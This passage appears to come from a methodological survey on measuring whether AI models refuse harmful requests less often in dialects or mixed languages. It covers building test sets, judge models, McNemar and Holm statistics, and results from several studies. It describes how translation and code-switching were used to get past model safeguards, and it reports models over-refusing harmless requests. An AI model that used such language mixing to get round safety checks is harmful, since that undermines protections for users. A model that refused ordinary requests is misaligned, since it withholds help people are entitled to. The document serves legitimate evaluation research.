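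Speakers have more freedom when they write requests from scratch. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had teams of speakers write 24,051 prompts in Standard Arabic and five regional dialects. The collection suits its main purpose, training and testing classifiers, but the prompts in one dialect aren't versions of those in another. In the adult-content category, all 3,775 Standard Arabic prompts are unsafe, while all 199 Algerian ones are safe. A model with perfect judgement would refuse far more of the Standard Arabic prompts, and a careless tester might attribute the difference to dialect.

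A tester can also start with real mixed-language sentences and translate them into standard English. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) uses this method to build Spanish–English training data. The mixed-language sentence in each pair is certain to be natural because a bilingual person wrote it. For a refusal test, it would be hard to find enough real mixed-language messages that ask for something harmful.

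Cost is the main obstacle to changing a request's form while keeping its meaning. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) describes hiring speakers to convert text by hand as effective but too expensive on a large scale. Most researchers therefore use machines for at least part of the work.

### Machine translation of parts

Zhou and colleagues marked phrases in an English request, translated each one separately with Google's translation system, and put the translations back into the otherwise unchanged English sentence. The Python question might become "How do I kill un proceso de Python que se ha congelado?" A tester can trace each difference between the two versions to one translated phrase.

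The program can produce unnatural prompts because it doesn't know where a bilingual speaker would switch or whether the pieces fit together grammatically. Zhou and colleagues had a model rate their prompts for naturalness from 1 to 5. Requiring a rating of at least 3 would have kept 95% of the prompts in a version with no switch between the marked phrases, but only 44% in one of the switched versions. They therefore removed only the prompts rated 1, the rating for prompts that couldn't be read as sentences.

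### Rewriting by a language model

Language models produce smoother mixtures, but the quality depends heavily on the instructions and the language. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 mix English with 12 other languages in a set of factual questions. Native speakers rated the results for naturalness, giving an average of 3.88 out of 5 when the model was told to follow the other language's grammar and 2.99 when it was told to follow English grammar. With the better instructions, Hindi–English in Hindi script scored 4.93, while English mixed with Toba Batak, an Indonesian language, scored 2.70.

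Eleven models then answered the questions. Mixing lowered their scores by about 11% on average, and the models did slightly better on the less natural mixtures with English grammar. A tester who chooses the more natural method may therefore get text that is a little harder for models to understand.

Rewriting also gives the tester less control. A model may change the word order, choose a synonym and drop a polite phrase while adding Spanish. *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (2025) argues that the number of such differences varies unpredictably, which makes it almost impossible to trace a sentence's naturalness to any one of them. Refusals are hard to trace to a single change for the same reason.

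Rewriting a request in dialect can add changes that caricature the dialect. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite prompts for image generators in five dialects of English. In one African American English version, a boy's "dynamic jump trick" became "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". The slang and the vague "and stuff" aren't rules of the dialect. If a safety filter reacted to this version, the tester couldn't tell whether the dialect or the slang was responsible.

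### Rule-based dialect conversion

A rule-based program gives testers the most control. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) provides rules for 189 grammatical features found across 50 dialects of English. Each rule searches a sentence for a grammatical pattern and changes only that pattern. A tester can apply a single feature, such as leaving out "is", to see whether it alone affects refusals, or adjust how often each feature appears. By default, the program applies obligatory features 100% of the time, moderately common ones 60% of the time and rare ones 30% of the time.

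Native speakers checked 92 of the rules and found that each worked more than 81% of the time, and 55 made no mistakes. Whole questions did worse, with speakers accepting 82.7% of the converted questions in Chicano English and 66.1% of those in Indian English, where the program made more changes. Small error rates add up. If each change independently has a 95% chance of being right, a sentence with eight changes has a 66% chance of being entirely right.

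The Chicano English rules changed only 21.6% of the questions. A tester who averaged over all the questions would include many pairs with two identical versions, so a true gap of 10 points on the changed questions would shrink to about 2 points overall.

Rewriting a request by rules can also exaggerate the dialect. Multi-VALUE and many similar tools take their features from eWAVE, an atlas of English grammar compiled by linguists. Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to rate how common these features are today, and the ratings matched the atlas for only 34% of them. The linguists found the text produced by earlier methods exaggerated and often old-fashioned, such as an "Irish" request beginning "Thou have any tips". The atlas also leaves out vocabulary and spelling, so it has no rule for changing "apartment" to "flat" or "color" to "colour".

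Some rewriting errors change the facts in a request. One earlier project gave a rewriting model a faulty example that dropped "yesterday" when it changed the tense. The model learned to delete expressions of time, turning "It rained on Monday" into "It has rained". If a user asked about a medicine they took on Monday, the same error would remove a detail that might matter to the answer.

In experiments on Korean dialects, *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) found that applying the conversion rules more often wasn't enough to bring synthetic text up to the level of real dialect, because the list of features was too short. The source text mattered more. In a small trial, formal written prose had places to apply rules drawn from conversation at only 39% of the rate in real speech. Asking for colloquial source sentences raised this to about 80%.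 A tester should therefore start with requests worded as people would type them.

Combining methods can keep most of the control with less work than writing everything by hand. Ziems and colleagues had speakers rephrase the faulty questions or remove the errors, leaving 1,498 corrected questions in Chicano English and 5,289 in Indian English. For a refusal test, the corrected set could provide the main result, and single-feature versions could help explain it.

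### Checking that the meaning survived

The easiest check is *back-translation*. A second system turns the new version back into standard English, and the tester compares the result with the original. Kim and colleagues back-translated more than 23,000 dialect prompts with a different model from the one that wrote them. A third model rated 98.5% of the back-translations as having the same content as the originals and under 0.1% as having different content. For the rest, its rating depended on the order of the two texts.

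Back-translation can miss an error that both systems make. Suppose the first system turns "the stove is leaking gas" into "the stove be leaking gas", which means it leaks regularly. If the second system also mistakes "be" for "is", it will reproduce the original sentence perfectly. Back-translation can also repair awkward grammar, so a perfect match is no evidence that anyone would write the translated sentence.

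Speakers can catch both problems if they rate meaning and naturalness separately. In the study by Winata and colleagues, French–English mixtures built on English grammar scored 4.89 out of 5 for accuracy of meaning but 1.09 for naturalness, a difference that a single overall score would not have shown. Automatic scores are a poor substitute for these ratings. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* reports that standard text-comparison measures agreed poorly with people's judgements of mixed sentences, and that a model used as a judge agreed only moderately.

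The wording of the question put to raters also matters. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans tended to say that human-written tweets from a collection of African American English didn't sound like something a Black American would say, but that a model's continuations of such tweets did, perhaps because the model used more of the features people associate with the dialect. Asking raters whether a request sounds like the dialect may therefore reward caricature. For a refusal test, it is more relevant to ask whether they would type the request to a chatbot.

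### Discarding the failures

Testers have to remove requests whose meaning has changed, but this can make the remaining set unrepresentative. Zhou and colleagues began with 300 harmful requests and ended with 190. The final set had none of the 45 copyright requests and only 3 of the 20 on chemical and biological topics, so the results provide almost no evidence about those subjects.

Some of these losses came from the check itself. A judge model labeled 24 copyright requests as having lost their intent in a version identical to the original. It also returned no verdict on many versions of the chemical and biological requests. A tester can detect such problems by including unchanged originals in the check.

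Pairing increases the losses, because one bad version removes the whole request. Zhou and colleagues needed nine versions of each request. If each version had an independent 95% chance of passing, all nine would pass for only 63% of requests.

A model asked to rewrite a harmful prompt can also refuse. Kim and colleagues kept only the harmful prompts that GPT-5.4 had converted into all five dialects, and those dropped because it refused were mostly sexual or violent. If models would refuse those prompts in any form, dropping them makes the average gap between forms look larger than it would be on the full set.

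A tester can also give the model the standard versions of the discarded requests. If it refuses 95% of the kept requests and 70% of the discarded ones, the final set is easier to recognise as harmful than the original set. A tester can also repeat the analysis with a stricter check. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how much more often ten models agreed to fetch a web page for a harmful request in Igbo than for the same request in English. The difference was 27.5 percentage points on all the requests and 23.3 on those with the most reliable translations, so poor translation is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

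### Controls for language and unfamiliar text

A test of Spanish–English mixing should include the same requests entirely in Spanish. If a model refuses 92% of harmful requests in English and 80% in Spanish, a rate of 86% in mixed language would be no surprise, since it lies halfway between the two, but 70% would suggest that mixing causes a problem of its own. Without the Spanish version, a tester would see a drop in both cases and could blame mixing for a weakness in Spanish.

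The tester should also report how mixed the sentences are and which formula was used to measure this. Winata and colleagues use a version of the Code-Mixing Index that adds the number of switches to the number of words outside the dominant language, then divides by the total number of words. For a ten-word message with seven Hindi words, three English words and four switches, this version gives 0.7, while the standard index gives 30 out of 100.

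Another control checks whether a model or filter reacts to dialect only because the text looks unusual, as it might react to bad typing. Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts until the misspelled version was about as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured this distance with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text. Subtracting the effect of the errors from the effect of the dialect gives an estimate of the effect specific to dialect.

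Two edits can change a request's embedding by the same amount but alter different words. Typing errors may damage the word that triggers a refusal, as in "How do I klil a Python process?", while a dialect version leaves "kill" intact. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, errors in words such as "grotesque" and "fleshy" cut a filter's toxicity score from 0.77 to 0.13. Comparing dialect with such errors could make the dialect's effect look larger than it is. A tester can reduce this problem by also testing errors that leave the sensitive words alone.

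### Why a tester shouldn't keep only the requests that the model understood

To find out whether the model can read a request, a tester can ask it, in a separate conversation, to restate the request in standard English. But analysing only the requests that the model restated correctly can make refusal rates appear to differ between forms when they don't, because the change of form affects which requests remain in the analysis.

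Suppose a test has 100 plainly worded harmful requests and 100 technical ones. In standard English, the model understands them all and refuses 95 of the plain ones and 75 of the technical ones, or 85% overall. In mixed language, it still understands every plain request but only 20 of the technical ones. It refuses the requests it understands at the same rates as before, so it refuses 95 plain ones and 15 technical ones, or 92% of the 120. A tester who compared only the understood requests in each form would wrongly conclude that mixing made the model more cautious. The overall rate rose because most of the technical requests, which the model refuses less often, were excluded from the mixed-language count.

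Statisticians call this conditioning on a *post-treatment variable*, one that the treatment can change. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns against it with a medical example. A drug may keep alive weak patients who would otherwise have died, so survivors who took it may be frailer on average than survivors who didn't. Comparing the two groups' health could then make a good drug look harmful.

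A refusal test has an advantage over a medical trial because the tester can give the model the same request in both forms. Keeping only the requests that the model understood in both forms would remove the false gap in the example. But the remaining 100 plain requests and 20 technical ones would not be the mixture the tester set out to study. The model might also restate a request correctly in one conversation and misread it in another. Zhou and colleagues report this kind of filtered analysis as a check on their main results, which include all the usable pairs.

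Keeping the misunderstood requests also has a practical purpose. If people who mix languages get worse answers because the model misreads them, a test that drops those requests will miss part of the harm.

### Scoring the responses

A tester needs separate labels for refusal, unsafe compliance and deflection. A model asked how to kill a frozen Python process might refuse to discuss killing, explain how to end the process, or describe how snakes survive cold weather. The refusal and the answer about snakes are both useless to the programmer, but they need different fixes.

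The distinction matters even more for harmful requests, because labelling answers only "harmful" or "not harmful" counts a confused answer as a safe one. Nawal and colleagues had four small models read web pages and answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. An automatic review of 200 answers labelled as not harmful found that only 40% were real refusals. Another 51.5% either cited the language as the problem or were unusable. Azime and colleagues call this kind of result "incidental non-assistance".

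A response can begin with an apology and then supply the harmful information, so Zhou and colleagues allow one response to be labeled as both refusal and unsafe compliance. They also count deflection as refusal, while Nawal and colleagues separate the two, so refusal rates from the two studies can't be compared directly.

Most studies use a *judge model* to assign the labels, since a large test can produce thousands of responses. To check a judge, people label a sample of the same responses, and the tester measures the agreement. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. If two judges each label 90% of responses as safe at random, they will agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

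κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Judge models are usually better at recognising refusals than at recognising unsafe compliance, where a response gives useful help with a harmful request. In a check by Zhou and colleagues, people labelled 185 responses without seeing the judges' answers. The two judge models agreed with the final human labels on at least 98% of refusal decisions, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.95. For unsafe compliance, agreement was about 96%, but the kappas were only 0.78 and 0.76. In most of the disagreements about unsafe compliance, the judge labelled a response unsafe and the people didn't.

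A lenient judge and a strict one can give similar estimates of the difference between two forms of a request. In an earlier pilot test, replacing one judge with another raised the overall measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%, but changed the estimated effect of translating the harmful part of a request only from 11.5 points to 9.9. The difference between forms can therefore be more trustworthy than the rates used to calculate it, provided that the judge is equally strict with both forms.

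That condition may fail when the model replies in the language of the request. Suppose the true refusal rate is 90% in both forms, and the judge misses 2% of refusals in English and 8% in mixed language. The measured rates would then be 88.2% and 82.8%, and the 5.4-point gap would come entirely from the judge's errors. Nawal and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings matched a native speaker's on 85% of English responses, 81% of Chinese responses and 78% of Hindi responses. In the Arabic test, a judge model agreed with a human on 77.7% of responses, with a kappa of 0.44.

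People who read the variety well need to check a sample from each form, ideally without knowing which form the request took. If no such readers are available, as with several of the languages Nawal and colleagues tested, agreement between two judge models is weaker evidence than their checks would be, because both models may misread the same text.

Some outputs are empty, perhaps because of a technical fault or a block by the provider. Counting them as "not refused" treats a failure as evidence about the model's decision. Zhou and colleagues treated them as missing, and calculated that scoring ten of them as non-refusals would have inflated their main gaps by 1.0 and 1.5 points. A tester should report the number of empty outputs in each form, and could check whether the result changes if they all count as refusals. If the tester knows that the provider's filter blocked a prompt, the block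 belongs in a separate category.

Length limits can cause a similar problem. In the same project, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10% of one model's responses, and the share varied by 6.8 percentage points between versions. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens reduced the overall share to 0.8%.

### Testing a difference between pairs

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 harmful requests in standard English and in mixed language, with these invented results:

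| | Refused in mixed form | Not refused in mixed form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in standard form | 170 | 15 | 185 |
| Not refused in standard form | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 173 | 27 | 200 |

The model refused 92.5% of the standard versions and 86.5% of the mixed ones, a form gap of 6 points. This gap comes entirely from the 18 of the 200 requests that the model treated differently in the two versions. It refused 15 of them only in the standard version and 3 only in the mixed version, so the gap equals (15 − 3)/200.

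*McNemar's test* asks how surprising the split of those 18 would be if form made no difference. Each of them would then be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3)]/2¹⁸ = 2 × 988/262,144 ≈ 0.0075

where C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k requests from 18. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a hundred tests, so the gap is probably real. Its size is much less certain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 2 to 10 points.

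Comparing each request with its own mixed-language version makes the test more sensitive, because it removes the large variation in how obviously harmful the requests are. If the tester had used 200 requests in standard English and a different 200 in mixed language, the same two refusal rates would give a p-value of about 0.05.

The test assumes that the 200 requests are independent. Twenty requests, each in ten slightly different wordings, would provide less evidence. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so it helps to run the standard version twice. If the outcome changes for 18 requests between those two runs, some of the 18 changes between forms are probably random too.

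### Many comparisons and small gaps

Researchers usually test more than one form. If a study tests ten dialects and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a finding, it has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one false positive when dialect has no effect, assuming the tests are independent.

The *Holm correction* keeps that chance below 5%. The researcher orders the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. If a p-value of 0.0075 is the smallest of six, it becomes 0.045 and still counts as a finding. If it is the smallest of ten, it becomes 0.075 and doesn't. The data for that form are the same in both cases, but running more tests makes coincidental findings more likely.

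Which tests researchers count can therefore decide the outcome, so they should choose them before seeing the results. Zhou and colleagues fixed six main comparisons in advance and also reported the results after correcting for all 46 comparisons in the analysis. A gap that fails the correction may still be real, but the study hasn't provided enough evidence to distinguish it from chance.

Small gaps need far more requests. If the same 18 out of 200 had split 11 to 7, the gap would be 2 points and the p-value would be 0.48. A split of 10 to 8 would mean a gap of 1 point and a p-value of 0.81. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap g at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of pairs needed is roughly

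n ≈ 7.85 × d/g²

where d is the share of pairs with different outcomes. With d at 9%, as in the example, a 6-point gap needs about 200 pairs, a 2-point gap about 1,800 and a 1-point gap about 7,000. Halving the gap quadruples the number. Fewer pairs are enough if the model is more consistent. With only 3% of pairs differing, about 590 would do for a 2-point gap.

Asking the model the same 200 questions many times gives a more precise result for those questions, but doesn't show whether another 200 would produce the same gap.

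Harmless requests need as much care as harmful ones, but they often get less. Zhou and colleagues had only 50 harmless requests left after their checks. The measured gaps on these ranged from −8 to +6 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. With so few requests, the test could miss a noticeable decline in how well a model answers ordinary questions in mixed language.

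## Do models refuse less when a request mixes languages?

Models usually refuse fewer harmful requests when the requests mix languages. The drop in refusal rate ranges from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the mixture. Part of the drop may come from the other language itself rather than the mixing, so the baseline is the same request translated entirely into that language.

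### Whole requests in another language

According to Zhang and colleagues, Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards nearly 80% of the time in 2023 by translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages. A year later, Deng and colleagues released MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, and found that models gave more unsafe answers outside English.

A model may also refuse a harmless request in English but not in translation. In an August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English that it did not refuse in machine-translated Swahili. The prompts were unfinished sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] tends to...". Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none of them in either language.

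GPT-5.2's refusals were probably more concentrated than the study suggests. The study reports a 17.8% refusal rate for "Black person", but it used 50 sentence templates per group, so any such rate should be a multiple of 2%. The figure may instead be the group's share of all 169 refusals, since 30 of 169 is 17.8%. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English prompts about a "Black person", or 60%, and completed all 50 in Swahili.

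Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals because the sentences are neutral. But declining can be reasonable, since a stereotype is an easy way to finish "A [group] tends to...". On race and ethnicity, 39.2% of GPT-5.2's completions contained a stereotype in English, compared with 51.2% in Swahili. Some of the increase may come from prompts that the model refused in English and answered in Swahili. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's rate also rose by 8.3 points, and it had refused none of the English prompts. Native speakers also found errors in the Swahili prompts, including an over-literal translation of "mixed-race", so some prompts didn't match their English versions.

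*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how 16 models responded to harmful requests in English and in African languages. A judge model, GPT-4.1, labelled each answer as a refusal, an unsafe answer or a deflection (an off-target answer). On average, refusals fell from 78% in English to about 63% in six African languages, while unsafe answers rose only from 16% to 17%. Deflections rose from 6% to 20%, so by these labels they account for nearly all of the drop in refusals.

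The gap has narrowed in OpenAI's newer models, from 38.5 points for GPT-3.5 to 18.3 for GPT-4o and 7.6 for GPT-5.2. Other recent models vary widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 81% of the harmful requests in English but 43% in African languages, and its unsafe answers rose from 14% to 33%. Claude Opus 4.8 refused about 80% in both. Gemma 3 refused more in African languages than in English.

These averages combine direct translations with requests that people adapted to, or wrote for, African settings. The setting matters in any language. In English, for example, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3% of the original requests and 23% of the adapted ones. The direct translations are the cleanest matched pairs, and they come with 100 harmless requests on similar topics, so we can calculate selectivity from the published rates (rounded here after subtraction).

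| Model | Harmful refused, English | Harmful refused, African languages | Harmless refused, English | Harmless refused, African languages | Selectivity, English | Selectivity, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 76% | 45% | 41% | 50 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 93% | 72% | 59% | 27 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 52% | 41% | 24% | 57 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 89% | 46% | 42% | 48 | 48 |

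Claude Haiku 4.5 became much worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-5.2 refused fewer of both, but the drop was larger for harmless requests, so its refusals became more selective.

All of these rates depend on GPT-4.1's judgments, which were unreliable in African languages. When native speakers labelled 1,500 of the answers in those languages, GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority verdict only 65% of the time, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. The native speakers rated 26% of GPT-5.2's answers in their sample as unsafe, compared with GPT-4.1's 9% for the full set. They also rated more answers unsafe for the other four models in the sample. The sample contained only 50 prompts per language, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-4.1 may well have missed unsafe answers, and the true increase in unsafe help outside English could be larger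 than one point.

### Eight languages in one sentence

The best-known test of refusals of mixed-language requests used far more languages than any bilingual speaker would. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, had GPT-4o combine the ten language versions of each of the 315 MultiJail prompts. The resulting requests each contained about eight languages, and only 21% of the tokens were English.

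The researchers gave these requests to ten models available in mid-2024. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained a refusal, contained anything unsafe, and gave a relevant answer to what the user meant. They call this last measure comprehension. GPT-4o's own results were as follows.

| | English | Chinese | Korean | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99% | 89% | 82% | 67% | 54% |
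| Unsafe response | 14% | 18% | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Comprehension | 89% | 94% | 93% | 59% | 67% |

Between English and the mixture, refusals fell by 45 points, but unsafe responses rose by only 12. A response can be labeled both a refusal and unsafe, so subtracting one change from the other doesn't show what replaced the refusals. In the mixture, 46% of responses contained no refusal and 26% were unsafe. Even if none of the unsafe responses contained a refusal, about 20% of all responses were neither refusals nor unsafe. That share was under 1% in English, so at least 19 of the 45 points of lost refusals were not replaced by unsafe responses.

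Confusion probably accounts for much of the drop in refusals. GPT-3.5 responded to one mixed request by translating "how to cut" into several languages, which is harmless. Claude 3 Sonnet's refusals fell from 99% to 67%, while its unsafe responses rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude had seen the prompts in training, because most came from a collection Anthropic had published.

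A small Qwen model had a more serious problem. Its refusal rate fell by 42 percentage points and its unsafe responses rose from 20% to 47%, though its comprehension fell only from 90% to 85%. It seems to have understood most of the mixed-language requests and helped with many of them.

Confusion doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's results either. It scored higher on comprehension for the mixed requests than for the Javanese ones but refused them less often. Yoo and colleagues built a second set of mixed requests using translations by a language model instead of people. GPT-4o's comprehension on this set was 87%, close to its English score, yet it refused only 67% of the requests. Yoo and colleagues think the human translations used more slang and indirect wording. If so, 13 points of the original drop came from the translators' phrasing rather than from mixing languages. The comprehension score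 is also an imperfect measure of reading, since GPT-4o did better in Chinese than in English.

These requests provide little evidence of how models treat bilingual people, because they are closer to a cipher than to everyday language. A single sentence could mix eight languages in Latin, Arabic, Thai, Korean, Chinese and Bengali script, and hardly anyone reads enough of them to judge whether it sounds natural. The students in Curaçao and Aruba rarely mixed languages within a message, and when they did, they nearly always paired English with one other language.

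Yoo and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and a Llama model on requests that mixed fewer languages. Unsafe responses increased with the number of languages, and even two-language requests produced more of them than single-language requests. Mixing two languages is closer to normal speech, but only 9 of the 45 possible pairs from their ten languages include English, and most of the others, such as Thai with Javanese, are rare in practice.

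The study has no refusal rates for harmless requests, so we can't calculate selectivity. On its general-knowledge comprehension questions, GPT-4o scored 99% in English and 83% in mixed language, so people who write this way would get worse answers to harmless questions too.

The headline result of 46.7% more successful attacks than in English is also hard to reconcile with the detailed figures. Across the six models in the main results, the average rate of unsafe responses more than doubled, from 14% to 30%. Akinode and colleagues cite *Multilingual Blending*, a 2025 study by Song and colleagues, as further evidence that mixing languages weakens safety training. More recent work has moved towards mixing two languages.

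### Two European languages in speech

*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models that accept spoken input, using 100 harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in all ten pairs of these languages. GPT-4o wrote the mixed versions, native speakers checked them, and a speech program read them aloud. The results below are averages over the nine models.

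| | One language | English with another | Two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Unsafe | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |
| Deflected | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |

Mixing English with another language reduced refusals by only 2.2 points, and a rise in deflections accounted for most of the drop. Refusals fell in seven models and rose in two, which is weak support for Ceccatelli and colleagues' conclusion that code-switching consistently weakens safety. For mixtures without English, they report a p-value of 0.012 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the direction and relative size of each model's change. Applying the same test to their published rates for English mixtures gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

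The one-language average is also a slightly unfair baseline, because English counts for a fifth of it but is one of the two languages in every English mixture. Models generally gave the fewest unsafe answers in English, so a fairer baseline for these mixtures would probably be a little above 81.5%, and the drop a little more than 2.2 points. For pairs without English, a fairer baseline would be lower, so the drop of nearly 12 points is probably somewhat overstated.

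Ceccatelli and colleagues also tested 100 harmless requests. When these mixed two languages other than English, the models answered 55.7% of them, down from 70.9% in one language, and deflected 16.7%, up from 4.6%. They refused the rest, about 27.6% of the mixed-language requests and 24.5% of the single-language ones. Mixed-language requests thus led to fewer refusals when harmful but slightly more when harmless, and selectivity dropped from about 57 points to 42. Model B in the earlier worked example shows the same pattern.

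Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poor comprehension can't explain the unsafe answers. They reason that a model that doesn't understand a harmful request should deflect, so worse comprehension alone ought to reduce unsafe help. Instead, unsafe help increased. This is good evidence that the models understood many of the mixed requests well enough to help with them, but it doesn't prove that they detected the harm. A model might follow the topic of a request but miss the one word that makes it dangerous. Evidence from inside models can help check for this.

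Some models also differ from the average pattern. Voxtral gave unsafe answers to 49.8% of the harmful requests in language pairs without English, but its rate in one language was already 46.8%, so mixing added only 3 percentage points. SALMoNN refused more when languages were mixed, from 72% in one language to 84% in pairs without English. This is hardly a success, because it also refused 62% of the harmless requests in one language and failed almost completely at transcribing speech.

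Some of the errors in this study may come from mishearing, which typed messages avoid. Its refusal rates also can't be compared directly with those from TukaBench, even though both studies took harmless requests from the same English collection, JailbreakBench. GPT-4o refused about 11% of these requests as speech in this study, averaged over all the languages and mixtures, but 45% as English text in TukaBench. The studies used different versions of the model and different instructions, and either difference could have affected the rates.

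### English mixed into African languages

Akinode and colleagues tested models on harmful requests about African settings, typed in mixtures of English and African languages. A language model wrote the mixed versions from examples by fluent bilingual speakers, and human annotators corrected them. The table, calculated from the published rates, compares the same requests in English, in African languages and in mixed form.

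| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Refused, mixed | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African languages | Unsafe, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 53% | 63% | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 76% | 83% | 9% | 13% | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73% | 70% | 76% | 24% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71% | 41% | 64% | 23% | 30% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 71% | 74% | 20% | 12% | 11% |

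Adding English to a request in an African language raised refusals in all five models, by 3 to 23 points. Most of the increase came from fewer deflections. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, deflected 29% of the requests in African languages and 14% of the mixed ones. Akinode and colleagues suggest that the English words help a model understand what the user wants.

Better understanding doesn't always lead to a refusal. The average rate of unsafe answers fell for every model in the table, but the rate rose in some individual languages. For DeepSeek 3.2, which isn't in the table, the rate was 4 to 5 points higher when requests in Hausa, Swahili or Yoruba included English. A model with weak safety training may give a more useful answer when the request is clearer.

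GPT-5.2 handled the mixed requests about as well as the English ones, and Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 handled them slightly better. The comparison probably makes the models look better at handling mixed language, relative to English, than they are. When collecting the original English requests, the researchers dropped those that GPT-5.2 easily refused. The rest are requests that GPT-5.2, and perhaps similar models, handle unusually badly in English, and the models may not have the same weakness when the requests are reworded. Translators also changed names and places to suit each country, so the versions aren't exact matches.

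The comparison between African languages and mixed language is less exposed to this problem, because the screening used neither form. But the harmless requests had no mixed versions, so the extra refusals could mean either that the models recognised more of the harm or that they became more cautious about everything.

The typed and spoken results are consistent. When a request mixes English with one other language, models refuse harmful requests nearly as often as they do in English or in an average single language, though Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o show larger drops from English. Refusal rates fall steeply when the mixture excludes English or includes many languages. None of these studies varied which words were in English, which may matter as much as the number of English words.

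### What a developer's own figures leave out

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The section of the system card on these tests gives only the rates for all the languages combined, while the card for Claude Mythos Preview gave them for each language.

A combined rate can hide a substantial gap between languages. Without standing instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% on harmful requests across seven languages. If each language had equal weight, it could have scored 94.67% in all seven, or 96% in six and under 87% in the seventh. Its over-refusal rate of 0% is more informative because it means the rate was zero, or extremely close to it, in every language.

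The same section has no results for requests that mix languages. It shows that Fable 5.1 rarely refuses harmless questions in either Hindi or English alone, but not whether that remains true when both appear in one sentence.

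## Does it matter which words are in which language?

If a model refuses the question about the frozen Python process because of the word "kill", translating "kill" into Spanish should affect the refusal more than translating "Python process". If the model is less cautious whenever a sentence contains some Spanish, which words are translated should matter much less. Translating the whole request can't distinguish these explanations, because it changes every word at once.

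Training can tie refusals to single words. In *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. Each version had its own keyword ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"), and only the responses to the roughly 51 requests containing that keyword included an explicit refusal. Each version became less willing to answer harmless questions that contained its keyword, while its responses to other harmless questions hardly changed.

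Refusal can depend on ordinary words as well as harmful ones. In the example from Xue and colleagues, training could also tie refusal to "can you help me". A good test therefore translates the harmful words in one version of the prompt and the ordinary words in another.

### Translating the instruction or the harmful content

Zhou and colleagues ran this kind of test in October 2026. They divided each harmful request into an instruction and the harmful content it is about. In the harmless request "Write a guide that explains how to kill a frozen Python process", the instruction is "Write a guide", and "kill a frozen Python process" takes the place of the harmful content. They wrote each part in English, Spanish or Chinese, which gave nine versions of every request. The connecting words stayed in English, so English was the matrix language in every version.

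The main comparison is between two versions with one translated part each:

- "Escribe una guía that explains how to kill a frozen Python process"
- "Write a guide that explains how to matar un proceso de Python congelado"

Both types of prompt mix the same two languages and contain the same request. Zhou and colleagues define the *component swap* as the refusal rate for the first type minus the rate for the second. A positive swap means the model refused less often when the harmful content was the translated part, as the trigger-word explanation predicts.

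The main analysis covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. After seeing those results, the researchers added GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small 4. The table shows how the models treated the 190 requests that passed the checks for meaning, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Refused, all English | Spanish swap, points | Chinese swap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | 5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
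| DeepSeek | 97.4% | 5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
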